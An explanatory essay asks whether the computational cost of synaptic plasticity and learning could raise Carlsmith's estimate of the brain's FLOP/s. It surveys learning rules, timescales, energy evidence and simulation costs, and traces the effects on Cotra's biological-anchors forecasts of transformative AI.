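# Could learning and synaptic plasticity raise Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power?

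## How Carlsmith arrives at a small cost for learning

The human brain learns partly by changing the strength of its synapses, the connections between neurons, while it works. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity, and nobody knows how much computation a machine would need to copy it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in his answer. His best guess for the whole brain is about 1e15 FLOP/s, within a plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A FLOP is one floating point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a computer performs per second.

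Carlsmith reaches these figures mainly by estimating the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He budgets separately for synaptic transmission (the immediate effect of a nerve impulse, or spike, on the receiving neuron), for whatever determines when a neuron fires, and for learning. He estimates learning in the same unit as transmission, FLOPs per spike through synapse, counting each arrival of one spike at one synapse. He puts the number of spikes through synapses at 1e13 to 1e15 per second across the whole brain, so each extra FLOP per spike adds 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s to the total. He has to determine whether learning takes a few operations each time a spike arrives at a synapse, or thousands. Nobody has measured this, so he relies on indirect evidence: the speed of synaptic changes, the computation required by known learning rules, the brain's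 energy use and the opinions of the people he interviewed.

### Timescales

Some of the changes that count as learning happen very rarely. Carlsmith cites figures suggesting that an adult human grows at most hundreds of new neurons a day. Zuo and colleagues found in 2005 that adult mice lost and formed only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines (the small bumps on a neuron where many synapses sit) over two weeks. As a rough calculation, if 5% of 1e14 human synapses turned over every two weeks, that would make about 4 million replacements a second, compared with roughly 1e14 spikes through synapses a second. Even at a million FLOPs per replacement, this would take 4e12 FLOP/s, or 4% of the 1e14 FLOP/s needed for one FLOP per spike. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. If turnover were a thousand times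 faster, the same 4e12 FLOP/s would allow only a thousand FLOPs per replacement, which still seems like plenty.

Existing synapses change strength more often than new ones grow, but Carlsmith argues that the chemistry behind these changes is slow. A lasting change may require the cell to build new receptors or ion channels. The chemical cascades that some neuromodulators set off take seconds or longer because they depend on diffusion, and biologists call gene transcription rapid when it happens within minutes. Some changes also require a lot of stimulation. In an early demonstration of long-lasting strengthening, from 1973, Bliss and Lømo stimulated the incoming fibres for several seconds at a time. A synapse that changed substantially at every spike would also be poorly suited to storing a memory for years.

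The weak point in this argument, as Carlsmith concedes, is that a synapse can change rarely while the processes that determine the change run all the time. Under a three-factor rule, for example, a synapse strengthens if the sending and receiving neurons were both active and dopamine arrived within about three seconds. The weight might change once an hour, but every time the two neurons fire together, something at the synapse has to record this in case dopamine follows. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, raises this in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, one of the interview notes that the funder published alongside Carlsmith's work. He thought that setting such "flag" variables might take a lot of fast computation, even if they act slowly. Some plasticity also depends on the order of two spikes to within a few milliseconds.

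Marblestone nonetheless thought thousands of FLOPs per spike would be very strange, since a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each of them is noisy. That seems plausible, but it is a different argument from the one about slowness. Slowness means that growth and writing a change into the synapse take little compute. It doesn't firmly limit the compute needed to work out which change to write, so Carlsmith needs actual learning rules to estimate that.

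### What known learning rules cost to run

Neuroscientists have not agreed on a model of how the brain learns, so Carlsmith collects example models and considers how much computation each would require. He took most of the figures from experts' comments and says that he did not investigate the models much himself.

| Learning rule | How it works | Carlsmith's cost figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | A synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the neurons on either side, sometimes with a reward or error signal | 3–5 FLOPs per update |
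| Benna and Fusi's synapse | Several linked variables per synapse, each changing at its own speed | About 2–30 times a model with one parameter per synapse, "very uncertain" |
| First-order gradient descent | Each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error | About 2 times a static network |
| Node perturbation | The network tries random changes and keeps those that bring reward | Less than 2 times a static network |
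| Second-order gradient descent | Like first-order, but takes account of the error's curvature as well as its slope | Large: grows as a polynomial in the number of neurons and synapses |

The Hebbian figure can be reconstructed from a rule that Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations at the University of Waterloo, often uses. The rule multiplies the sending neuron's activity by the receiving neuron's activity and by an error signal, then adds the result to the weight. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* puts this at three to five operations per synapse and notes that the total depends on how often the updates happen. Carlsmith's per-spike estimate assumes that they happen when spikes do, and updating at fixed time intervals instead would take far more computation.

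Gradient descent takes more computation, though not much more. When a neural network runs forward, it multiplies the sending unit's activity by the connection's weight, once for each connection, and adds the product to the receiving unit's total. To learn, it compares its output with the correct one and sends the error back along the same connections, multiplying by the same weights, to calculate how much each unit contributed to the error. The backward pass therefore repeats the forward pass's work in the other direction. Konrad Kording, who favoured gradient descent as the anchor for learning in the brain, makes the same point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*.

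Computing the weight change itself takes one more multiplication per connection, of the sending unit's activity by the receiving unit's error. Counting it brings the total closer to three times the static network's computation than to two. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter, a computer scientist whose best guess was two, also mentions work on automatic differentiation (a general technique for computing gradients in software) with an overhead of at most six. The choice among these numbers hardly matters, because the overall estimate spans four orders of magnitude.

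In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, doubts the proposals for backpropagation in the brain and expects a simpler rule that takes a small number of FLOPs per spike. Blake Richards of McGill University, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, favours a method whose computation grows the way backpropagation's does. His reasons also explain why the two remaining alternatives, gradient-free and second-order methods, get little weight. Node perturbation takes less computation per step, but it needs more steps as the network grows, and people learn new tasks from less data than it would require.

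Second-order methods are arguably much better for learning, but they take a lot of computation. A full description of the curvature needs an entry for every pair of weights, so for 1e14 synapses it would have 1e28 entries. Carlsmith had yet to hear anyone argue that the brain uses such methods or propose how it could. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought it extremely implausible that it does.

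How much compute these multiples add depends on the baseline. Doubling an estimate of one FLOP per spike adds little, while doubling the compute for an elaborate neuron model might add a lot. If the brain tunes its ion channels as well as its synapses, as Kording suggests, the baseline itself would change.

### A synapse with many variables

Benna and Fusi's model is the most interesting entry in the table, because its extra cost buys something. A synapse that changes easily picks up new memories but soon overwrites the old ones, and a rigid synapse keeps old memories but cannot learn. Benna and Fusi's answer, from 2016, is to give each synapse a chain of variables. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, describe the chain as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the synapse's working strength.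 Learning raises or lowers that level, and liquid then flows between neighbours until the levels even out:

Cₖ · duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

Here uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ is the area of its base, and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next beaker. Each base is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each beaker responds about four times more slowly than the one before. The deep beakers hold a long-run average of the synapse's past and pull the working strength back towards it. Memories then fade roughly with the square root of time, without the synapse storing the date and size of every change.

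Kaplanis and colleagues tested whether complex synapses help an artificial agent that learns by trial and error. In a simple grid world where a reward moved between two corners every 10,000 episodes, three variables per learned value let the agent readjust much faster than a control. They then trained a neural network alternately on two small games, Cart-Pole and Catcher, with 30 variables for each of its parameters. The agent with complex synapses recovered its old skill faster after a switch, while the control could not relearn Cart-Pole after Catcher at all, according to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024). The games are simple and the experiment was meant only as a proof of principle, but the extra variables reduced a kind of forgetting that is a real problem for neural networks.

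Carlsmith reports that 30 extra variables per synapse lengthened the run time by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, though he adds that he is not sure about the details. At the end of each episode, the program trained the network on a batch of 64 stored experiences and took one large step of the beaker equation in place of 64 small ones. The network's forward and backward passes took roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter for each experience, or nearly 400 for the whole batch. One step of the equation takes about 6 FLOPs per beaker, or around 180 for 30 beakers. This increases the computation for the batch by about half, which is close to the bottom of the reported slowdown. A biological synapse that updated its whole chain of beakers at every spike could not spread those 180 FLOPs over a batch. It would need them for each spike, which is more than the 100 that Carlsmith allows at the top of his range.

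If each beaker is four times slower than the last, it can be updated a quarter as often, and the total then levels off at about 8 FLOPs per spike as the chain gets longer. A long memory doesn't need many beakers either, since seventeen would reach past a hundred years, starting from a timescale of one second. So Carlsmith's allowance for this model looks sufficient, provided that the slow variables can be updated less often.

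It is unclear what the variables correspond to in a living brain. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) suggests chemical concentrations, with two-state switches for the slowest variables, but it also considers processes that span several neurons or even several brain areas. In that case, ordinary spikes, which Carlsmith has already counted, would do part of the computation. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) suggests that there could be as many variables as there are biochemical processes involved in consolidating a memory, which would require more computation.

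### Energy

Carlsmith also tries to estimate how much computation learning requires from how the brain uses energy. Lennie estimated in 2003 that ordinary signaling takes more than half of the energy the neocortex uses: 28% to hold neurons at their resting voltage, 13% to pump back the ions that spikes let through, and 13% for spiking itself. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, take another 10% to maintain their own resting voltage. The remaining 36% covers learning and everything else. If FLOPs were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the FLOPs needed for signaling alone, though Carlsmith calls this inference very naive.

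Later estimates of plasticity's share of energy use are even lower. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* cites Karbowski's estimate, based on rat data, that plasticity uses 4.0 to 11.2% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission. In the model in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, plasticity in most cases uses at most 1 to 10% as much energy as neurons' electrical activity, in both humans and macaques. It reaches 100% only when synapses are noisier than seems physiologically plausible.

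Experiments on whole animals show that learning can use a noticeable amount of energy. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, review experiments in which fruit flies that formed a long-term memory and then went without food died about 20% sooner than untrained flies. In other experiments, flies doubled their sugar intake while forming such memories. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* puts the energy used at 10 millijoules per bit, which is what a 20-watt human brain uses in half a millisecond. These results need not conflict with the small shares above, since the extra energy seems to go to lasting changes that require new protein. Flies use much less energy when training is so rapid that only a less permanent memory forms.

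Carlsmith's best argument that energy use tracks FLOPs is that it would be surprising if the part of a computer doing 99% of the processing drew less than half the power. But he acknowledges that a process can use very little energy and still take an enormous number of FLOPs to model.

Li and van Rossum's model shows how energy use can fall while the number of operations rises. They calculate that a single artificial neuron with 1,000 synapses, learning 1,900 patterns by a standard rule, uses about 900 times more energy than it needs to, because it keeps undoing earlier changes. They propose holding new changes in a temporary component that uses little energy, and making them permanent only when they pass a threshold. In a network of spiking neurons this saved 80% of the energy, on the favourable assumption that the temporary component neither decays nor needs energy to maintain. A computer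 using this method would do more work per update, because it would have to track a second variable for each synapse and check the threshold. The energy figures are therefore consistent with learning needing little computation, but they are weak evidence for it.

### What the experts expected

Several of Carlsmith's interviewees were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse for learning. Richards would allow an order of magnitude for learning on top of roughly one FLOP for transmission. Marblestone's best guess for everything that happens at a synapse was 10 to 100 FLOPs. Pearlmutter thought it fairly reasonable to allow 100 for transmission, with a factor of two for learning. Rahul Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 book on low-power bioelectronics, estimates a total of at least 50 FLOPs per spike, including at least 10 for learning.

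These opinions shouldn't count as separate evidence because they partly repeat the table above. As Carlsmith says, some of the experts based their numbers on Hebbian rules or gradient descent. Pearlmutter says he picks a factor of two because it is a number people understand, from algorithms known to work at scale. That is a sensible starting point, but it describes the brain only if learning in the brain takes a similar amount of computation. Zador attributes his views to gut feeling and scientific aesthetic. Eliasmith has firmer grounds, since his simulation SPAUN performs several perceptual and motor tasks with 6.5 million simple model neurons, and he adds complexity only when a model fails without it. Even he says that nobody knows which of the brain's biophysical processes matter for learning.

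In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, Eric Jonas of the University of Chicago calls learning even more uncertain than what determines when neurons fire, and he puts the error bars on the whole exercise at about ten orders of magnitude. He says researchers can reliably produce plasticity in a dish but have far less access to what happens in a behaving animal. He also suspects his colleagues are too quick to believe that the brain does whatever is popular in machine learning.

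Views like his may be more common than the interviews suggest. Carlsmith did not seek a representative sample. He talked to people who were willing to discuss the question, some of them recommended by other interviewees or people in his wider network, and he admits that this plausibly skewed the group towards lower estimates.

### The budget

Carlsmith estimates that learning takes from under 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. The low end applies if learning is so slow that its compute is negligible compared with that of transmission. A middle figure of 1 to 10 covers Hebbian rules, short-term plasticity (changes in a synapse's strength that fade within minutes at most) and gradient descent on a simple baseline. The top figure of 100 is meant to cover the compute-heavy version of Benna and Fusi's synapse model, with some margin for other complexities. For the whole brain, this gives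 a range from under 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith sets almost exactly the same limits for synaptic transmission and for the computation that determines when neurons fire, so his overall estimate stays at 1e13 to 1e17. Adding the three ranges would give 3e13 to 3e17, but he considers that precision misleading when the inputs are so rough. The ranges match because he began with one FLOP per spike, judged that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover the complexities he had come across, and applied much the same margin throughout. He describes the low and high figures as neither principled nor fully independent.

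Learning doesn't change Carlsmith's range partly because of how he built it. The upper limit already covers anything up to 100 FLOPs per spike, and only a figure well above that could raise it. Learning has more effect on where the estimate falls within the range. Carlsmith's best guess is that short-term plasticity alone needs at least a few FLOPs per spike. At that rate, the brain's total stays under 1e15 FLOP/s only if fewer than about 3e14 spikes pass through its synapses each second.

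## How learning could cost far more, and the replies

Carlsmith's low figure for learning depends more on his choice to count updates by spikes than on which learning rule he picks, since a typical synapse receives one spike a second or fewer. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed time steps, whether or not anything has happened there. With steps of one millisecond, each synapse is updated a thousand times a second.

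| Number of synapses | Timing of updates | FLOPs per update | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | At each spike, one per second | 10 | 1e15 |
| 1e14 | Every millisecond | 1 | 1e17 |
| 1e15 | Every millisecond | 10 | 1e19 |

The second row has a tenth as many FLOPs per update as the first, but its total is a hundred times higher. In the third row, only the clock is an exotic assumption. 1e15 is the top of the usual range for the number of synapses, and ten FLOPs would be enough for a fairly simple rule. The ticks could also be shorter. Some neurons in the owl's auditory system detect timing differences of under ten microseconds, though Chris Eliasmith's simulations typically use steps of one millisecond.

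Counting computation per spike is easy to defend for transmission alone, because a synapse with a constant weight requires no calculation until a spike arrives. IBM's cortical simulator C2 works roughly this way, updating its neurons on a clock and its synapses only when spikes reach them. Carlsmith warns that plasticity is different, but he still counts its computation per spike, and he names counting per time step as one of the most obvious ways to get a higher estimate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether anything changes at a synapse between spikes that a computer would have to track.

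### What could be changing between spikes

Suppose each compartment of a neuron (a piece small enough to treat as one unit) contains about ten quantities that affect one another nonlinearly and change about 100 times a second. These might include the concentrations of calcium and various enzymes, the strength of a synapse, and other properties the cell can adjust. At one FLOP per quantity per update, each compartment would require 1,000 FLOP/s. Multiplied by 1e14 synapses, the total would be 1e17 FLOP/s.

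Such processes can affect learning, even though people usually leave them out because they are too slow to affect thought. A reaction that takes ten seconds can't contribute to recognizing a face, which takes a fraction of a second, but it can still determine how strong the synapse will be tomorrow.

However, this multiplication applies the ten quantities in each compartment to a count of synapses. The number of compartments matches the number of synapses if every synapse has its own separate chemistry, which is possible because many synapses sit on their own spines. Larger compartments would lower the total. Carlsmith illustrates computation in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, using a neuron with ten subunits of 100 inputs each. If each subunit were one compartment, the brain would have 1e12 compartments and the total would be only 1e15 FLOP/s.

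However, one FLOP per quantity is very little for a nonlinear system. If each of the ten quantities depended on all the others, each update would involve around 100 influences, and the total for 1e14 synapses would be at least 1e18. The argument therefore supports anything from 1e15 to 1e18, depending on details that nobody has measured. Its headline figure of 1e17 is at the top of Carlsmith's range, though it is a hundred times his best guess.

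Bhalla, a computational neuroscientist whom Carlsmith cites on the molecular machinery of synapses, arrives at a similar number. In 2014 he suggested that the chemistry inside a neuron performs about a million "computations per second", or 1e17 per second across 1e11 neurons. But one of these computations may not correspond to one FLOP, and learning may not need everything the chemistry does. Modeling the chemistry in more detail would take far more computing power. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom roughly estimated that it would take 1e27 FLOP/s to follow the states of the brain's protein complexes and 1e43 FLOP/s to follow single molecules.

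Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits in crustaceans, doubts that fast and slow processes separate neatly. She told Carlsmith that the usual divisions come partly from the limits of experiments and models, and that in a real nervous system the processes interact across timescales from milliseconds to years. If a simulation had to update its slow variables as often as its fast ones, learning would take far more computation. It's not obvious that it would have to, because a variable that barely changes in a second can interact with a fast one and still need only occasional updates.

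### More things to tune, or costlier neurons

Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might be optimizing its ion channels as well as its synapses, which would raise the number of things that learning adjusts. Ion channels are pores in a neuron's membrane that let charged particles through and so shape how the cell responds to its inputs. A brain has considerably more of them than synapses. Kording also thinks that the computations behind plasticity probably involve many factors spread across the cell.

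The amount of extra computation depends on how many channels the cell can tune separately. Neurons are known to change their electrical properties by making more or fewer channels of a given kind, or by altering how those channels behave. If a neuron tuned ten kinds of channel in each of ten compartments, it would have 100 extra numbers to learn, compared with at least 1,000 synapses, so the total computation would hardly change. Kording's proposal makes learning require much more computation only if the cell tunes channels in very small groups, or if working out the right change requires tracking the channels from moment to moment.

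Learning could require far more compute if it multiplies the FLOP/s needed for a more detailed neuron model. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 120 FLOPs for each tenth of a millisecond, or roughly 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Gradient descent would double or triple that. Results from Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020 imply a much higher figure. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed seven layers of 128 channels each to do so accurately. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The larger network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e21 for the whole brain, and perhaps 6e21 with gradient descent.

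Carlsmith gives this result little weight. It came from a single study, unpublished at the time, the network was meant to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and a more thorough search might find a smaller one. The result is also mainly about neurons. Nearly all of the increase is present before any learning is added, so someone who accepted the result would have to abandon Carlsmith's range even for a brain with fixed synapses.

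### Skipping the quiet periods

A computer doesn't always have to step through the time between spikes. Many learning rules use a trace, a number that jumps when a spike arrives and then decays exponentially. If the trace has the value x just after one spike, its value after a gap of Δt is

x · e^(−Δt/τ)

where τ sets how quickly it decays. A program on a millisecond clock multiplies the trace by a constant slightly below one, a thousand times a second. A program that waits for the next spike can get the same answer in one go: it subtracts the two spike times, divides by τ, takes an exponential, multiplies, and adds the new jump. Counting ten FLOPs for the exponential, this comes to about 14 FLOPs. At one spike a second, that is 14 FLOP/s per synapse instead of about 1,000.

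Rules that compare the spike timing of two neurons also need an update when the receiving neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of events. But a trace of one neuron's spikes is the same at all of its outgoing synapses, so the program can keep one copy per neuron. Even updating 1e11 traces every millisecond would take only 1e14 FLOP/s.

The dopamine flags that worried Adam Marblestone are a little harder to simulate, because each one belongs to a particular pair of neurons. But if they decay exponentially, the same trick mostly works. Dopamine reaches many synapses at once, so a program can calculate its time course once for all of them, then bring each synapse up to date at its next spike.

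Variables that interact can still sometimes be updated across a gap in one step. The equations for Benna and Fusi's beakers are linear, so they have an exact solution for a gap of any length. Nonlinear systems, such as one where the speed of a reaction depends on the product of two concentrations, generally have no such formula, and the computer has to take small steps. The argument from ten interacting quantities therefore holds only if their interactions are nonlinear in ways that matter for learning.

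Even then, the computer may need to update the ten quantities only while they are changing. Suppose a spike disturbs them for a tenth of a second, after which they settle. Ten updates of ten quantities make 100 FLOPs per spike, which is the top of Carlsmith's range. If neighboring synapses and the cell's voltage keep disturbing the chemistry so that it never settles, the synapse again needs 1,000 FLOPs a second. Whether to count spikes or ticks therefore depends on how long a synapse's chemistry keeps changing, which experiments could investigate.

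### Whether the chemistry is the algorithm

Simulating a mechanism can take far more computation than doing the mechanism's job. Carlsmith shows this by imagining his own method applied to a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, by someone who doesn't understand how the chip works. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. One FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 1e14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. He also mentions that a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, used about a million cycles of a modern computer for each cycle of the original chip.

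Learning could be a similar case. A complicated chain of reactions might only keep a count or record that a synapse was recently active. A cell might need ten interacting chemicals to build one reliable timer out of unreliable parts, and a computer could replace them with a single variable.

The analogy is limited because engineers design transistors so that only "on" and "off" matter, while evolution had no comparable reason to keep the details of a synapse from mattering. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, not by simplifying. Carlsmith also admits that his method can give too low an estimate if the chosen level of detail leaves out something essential. The chip examples are a good reason to ignore totals like 1e27, but they don't show whether 1e17 should be 1e15, because that depends on what the chemistry is for.

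A synapse's limited storage is mild evidence that its learning rule takes little computation. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, and other estimates are lower. The evidence is only mild because a small output can still take a lot of computation. In a similar argument about neurons, Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. Synapses presumably don't do anything like factoring, so the storage limit still counts as some evidence.

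Carlsmith's most general reply is that ignorance about how the brain learns is not in itself a reason to expect a high compute requirement. A high number isn't the best guess just because nobody can rule it out. This is right, but it doesn't show that a high number is unlikely, and Carlsmith himself gives one a substantial probability. For a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, he puts about 20% on a requirement between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s and another 5% above that. One of his reasons for the 20% is that learning might involve important changes at synapses every millisecond that no model can simplify away.

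He also says he could be persuaded by evidence that simple learning rules run into a problem that a more complex rule solves in a biologically plausible way. His example is Benna and Fusi's model of the synapse, and he allows that other models with similar support might need more computation.

### How much the brain's energy allows

Physics gives a rough upper limit on computing power that doesn't depend on knowing how the brain learns. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7e21 bits per second. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, which erases at least eight bits. A computer running on the same power could therefore perform at most about 1e21 of these FLOPs per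 second.

This isn't a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because the brain might not compute in a way that resembles FLOPs. In principle, a computer can perform any calculation while erasing very little, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Carlsmith relies more on the observation that the brain's parts are nowhere near that efficient. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2e20 of these molecules per second, which would put the ceiling below 2e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith is more cautious and gives a probability of less than 10% that matching the brain requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

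The ceiling should cover learning too, since the 20 watts supply the whole brain, including the chemistry at its synapses. At Christiano's exchange rate, learning would use half of the brain's ATP if it took the 1e19 FLOP/s in the last row of the table, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that plasticity takes a small share of the brain's energy. If that share were a tenth, learning could use up to 2e18 FLOP/s. But the ten-quantity estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s would need only 0.5% of the ATP, so energy is no objection to it. The exchange rate is also only one adviser's judgment.

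### Memory and the speed of real simulations

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conclude that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors, not raw processing power. They discuss plasticity only briefly, so this doesn't show how much more hardware a simulation would need to include learning.

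A simulation on the scale of the human brain had the same bottlenecks. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) simulated 86 billion simple neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of graphics processors. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The run time less than doubled, although the number of spikes rose more than fourfold. A straight line through those two results suggests that a second of brain time would still take almost 50 seconds if the neurons hardly fired at all. Lu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the limits on speed to memory access and communication.

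Lu and colleagues use fixed synaptic weights in their neuron equations, so these timings don't include the time learning would take. The slowdown of 1.5 to 2 times that Kaplanis and colleagues measured is a poor substitute, because their small game-playing agent didn't require moving data among thousands of processors.

Carlsmith's figures for the V100 chip suggest that memory bandwidth could limit a simulation of learning more than FLOP/s would. A V100 holds about 3e10 bytes, so storing 1e14 synapses at one byte each would take over 3,000 chips. Together those chips could perform more than 3e17 FLOP/s, which is above the top of his range for the brain. But each chip can read only about 1e12 bytes per second, enough to read its entire memory about 33 times. A simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would have to do that 1,000 times a second, so it would run about 30 times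 slower than a real brain even if the arithmetic took no time. Updating synapses only at spikes would need a small fraction of the bandwidth.

Storing ten quantities per synapse instead of one would raise the number of chips needed to over 30,000. Those chips would still be about three times too slow to update every quantity 100 times a second, although they would have far more than the 1e17 FLOP/s that the calculation requires.

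Learning also rules out one way of saving memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early brain-scale simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Carlsmith reports that Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he had the program regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A program can do this as long as the synapses follow a fixed recipe, but it has to store any changes that come from experience.

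## What a higher cost of learning would do to bio anchors forecasts

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses Carlsmith's work to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimates how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms, lowers that figure for each later year as algorithms improve, and compares it with what companies could buy as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

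The brain's FLOP/s doesn't directly tell us how much compute training would take, so Cotra divides her probability among six hypotheses. Three of them use a "horizon", which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Weight | Median training FLOP | Increase if brain FLOP/s rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
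| Lifetime | One brain's computation while growing up | 5% | 1e28 | Up to 10 times |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-sized network, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 20% | 1e31 | About 60 times |
| Genome | A network that runs like a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 3e33 | 10 times |
| Medium-horizon neural network | As above for short horizon, with feedback in hours or days | 30% | 3e34 | About 60 times |
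| Long-horizon neural network | The same, with feedback in months or years | 15% | 1e38 | About 60 times |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 | Between almost nothing and 10 times |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training takes more than any of these. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra's chart shows every anchor except evolution reaching a 50% chance by 2060 at the latest, and the evolution anchor reaching it around 2090.

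### The lifetime anchor

If learning takes more computation, the lifetime anchor is affected most directly. Cotra multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, and gets 1e24 FLOP. The brain learns throughout those years, so if the 1e15 leaves out nine tenths of the computation, the total should be 1e25. If learning doubles the computation, the total is 2e24, and if it multiplies it by a thousand, the total is 1e27. The estimate of 1e17 FLOP/s, based on ten interacting quantities at every synapse, gives 1e26.

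Cotra sets her median about 1,000 times higher than the 1e24, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. She does so partly because artificial networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also cites a comparison in which human technologies cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

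This adjustment may overlap with a high estimate of the computation that learning requires. People may learn from so little data because their brains do more computation on each experience. If so, the brain's extra FLOPs and the networks' extra data partly reflect the same difference, and multiplying by both would exaggerate the total.

Cotra then assumes that anything below 1e23 FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar took, can't be enough, and she partly discounts everything up to 1e27, because some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if it took so little compute. This correction removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median from 1e27 to 1e28. A higher figure for the brain would leave less of the distribution in the discounted range, so the final median would rise by somewhat less than the overhead. If learning takes more compute, the lifetime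 anchor would therefore give a later date, but Cotra would also lose one of her main reasons for doubting it.

The lifetime anchor has little influence on the overall forecast because its weight is only 5%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives Cotra's probability of transformative AI before 2050 as about 47%, and her median is 2052, so each year near the median adds around 1.5 percentage points. Even if the lifetime anchor had contributed its full 5 points by 2052, reducing that contribution to zero would delay the median by only three or four years.

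### Whether the neural network anchors would count learning twice

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they use the brain's FLOP/s differently. Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and adds a factor of ten, because artificial networks may be less efficient, to get 1e16 FLOP/s for running the model. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, allows that the framework may have underestimated the brain's effective size, which would make the model bigger still. Training is a separate calculation:

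Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the horizon in seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train them, where α is about 0.8. For the short-horizon anchor, F is 1e16 and the median H is 32 seconds, so dividing a total of 1e31 FLOP by F·H gives roughly 3e13 data points.

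In this formula, learning happens in training. An ordinary trained network runs with fixed weights, whereas a brain learns as it runs. If F included all the compute the brain uses for synaptic plasticity, the formula would count learning twice, because every second of training would include compute for the brain's method of learning on top of the data and weight updates that the model's own method requires. For the short-horizon anchor, F should therefore cover only what the brain does with its synapses held fixed.

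The formula has no separate factor for gradient descent's backward pass. Unless K already includes it, training might take two or three times as much compute as the formula gives. But this factor would multiply the final total only once and wouldn't make the model itself larger.

The case is different if the model has to keep learning after training. Cotra's long-horizon anchor assumes that a transformative model needs an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning a complex new skill over several months. Training would then have to produce a good learner, much as evolution did, and the model would do its own learning each time it ran. It would therefore be correct to count learning in F as well as in training. How much it should add to F is unclear, because a network can adapt to new information by changing its internal activity without changing any weights, and the compute needed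 to run it may already cover that.

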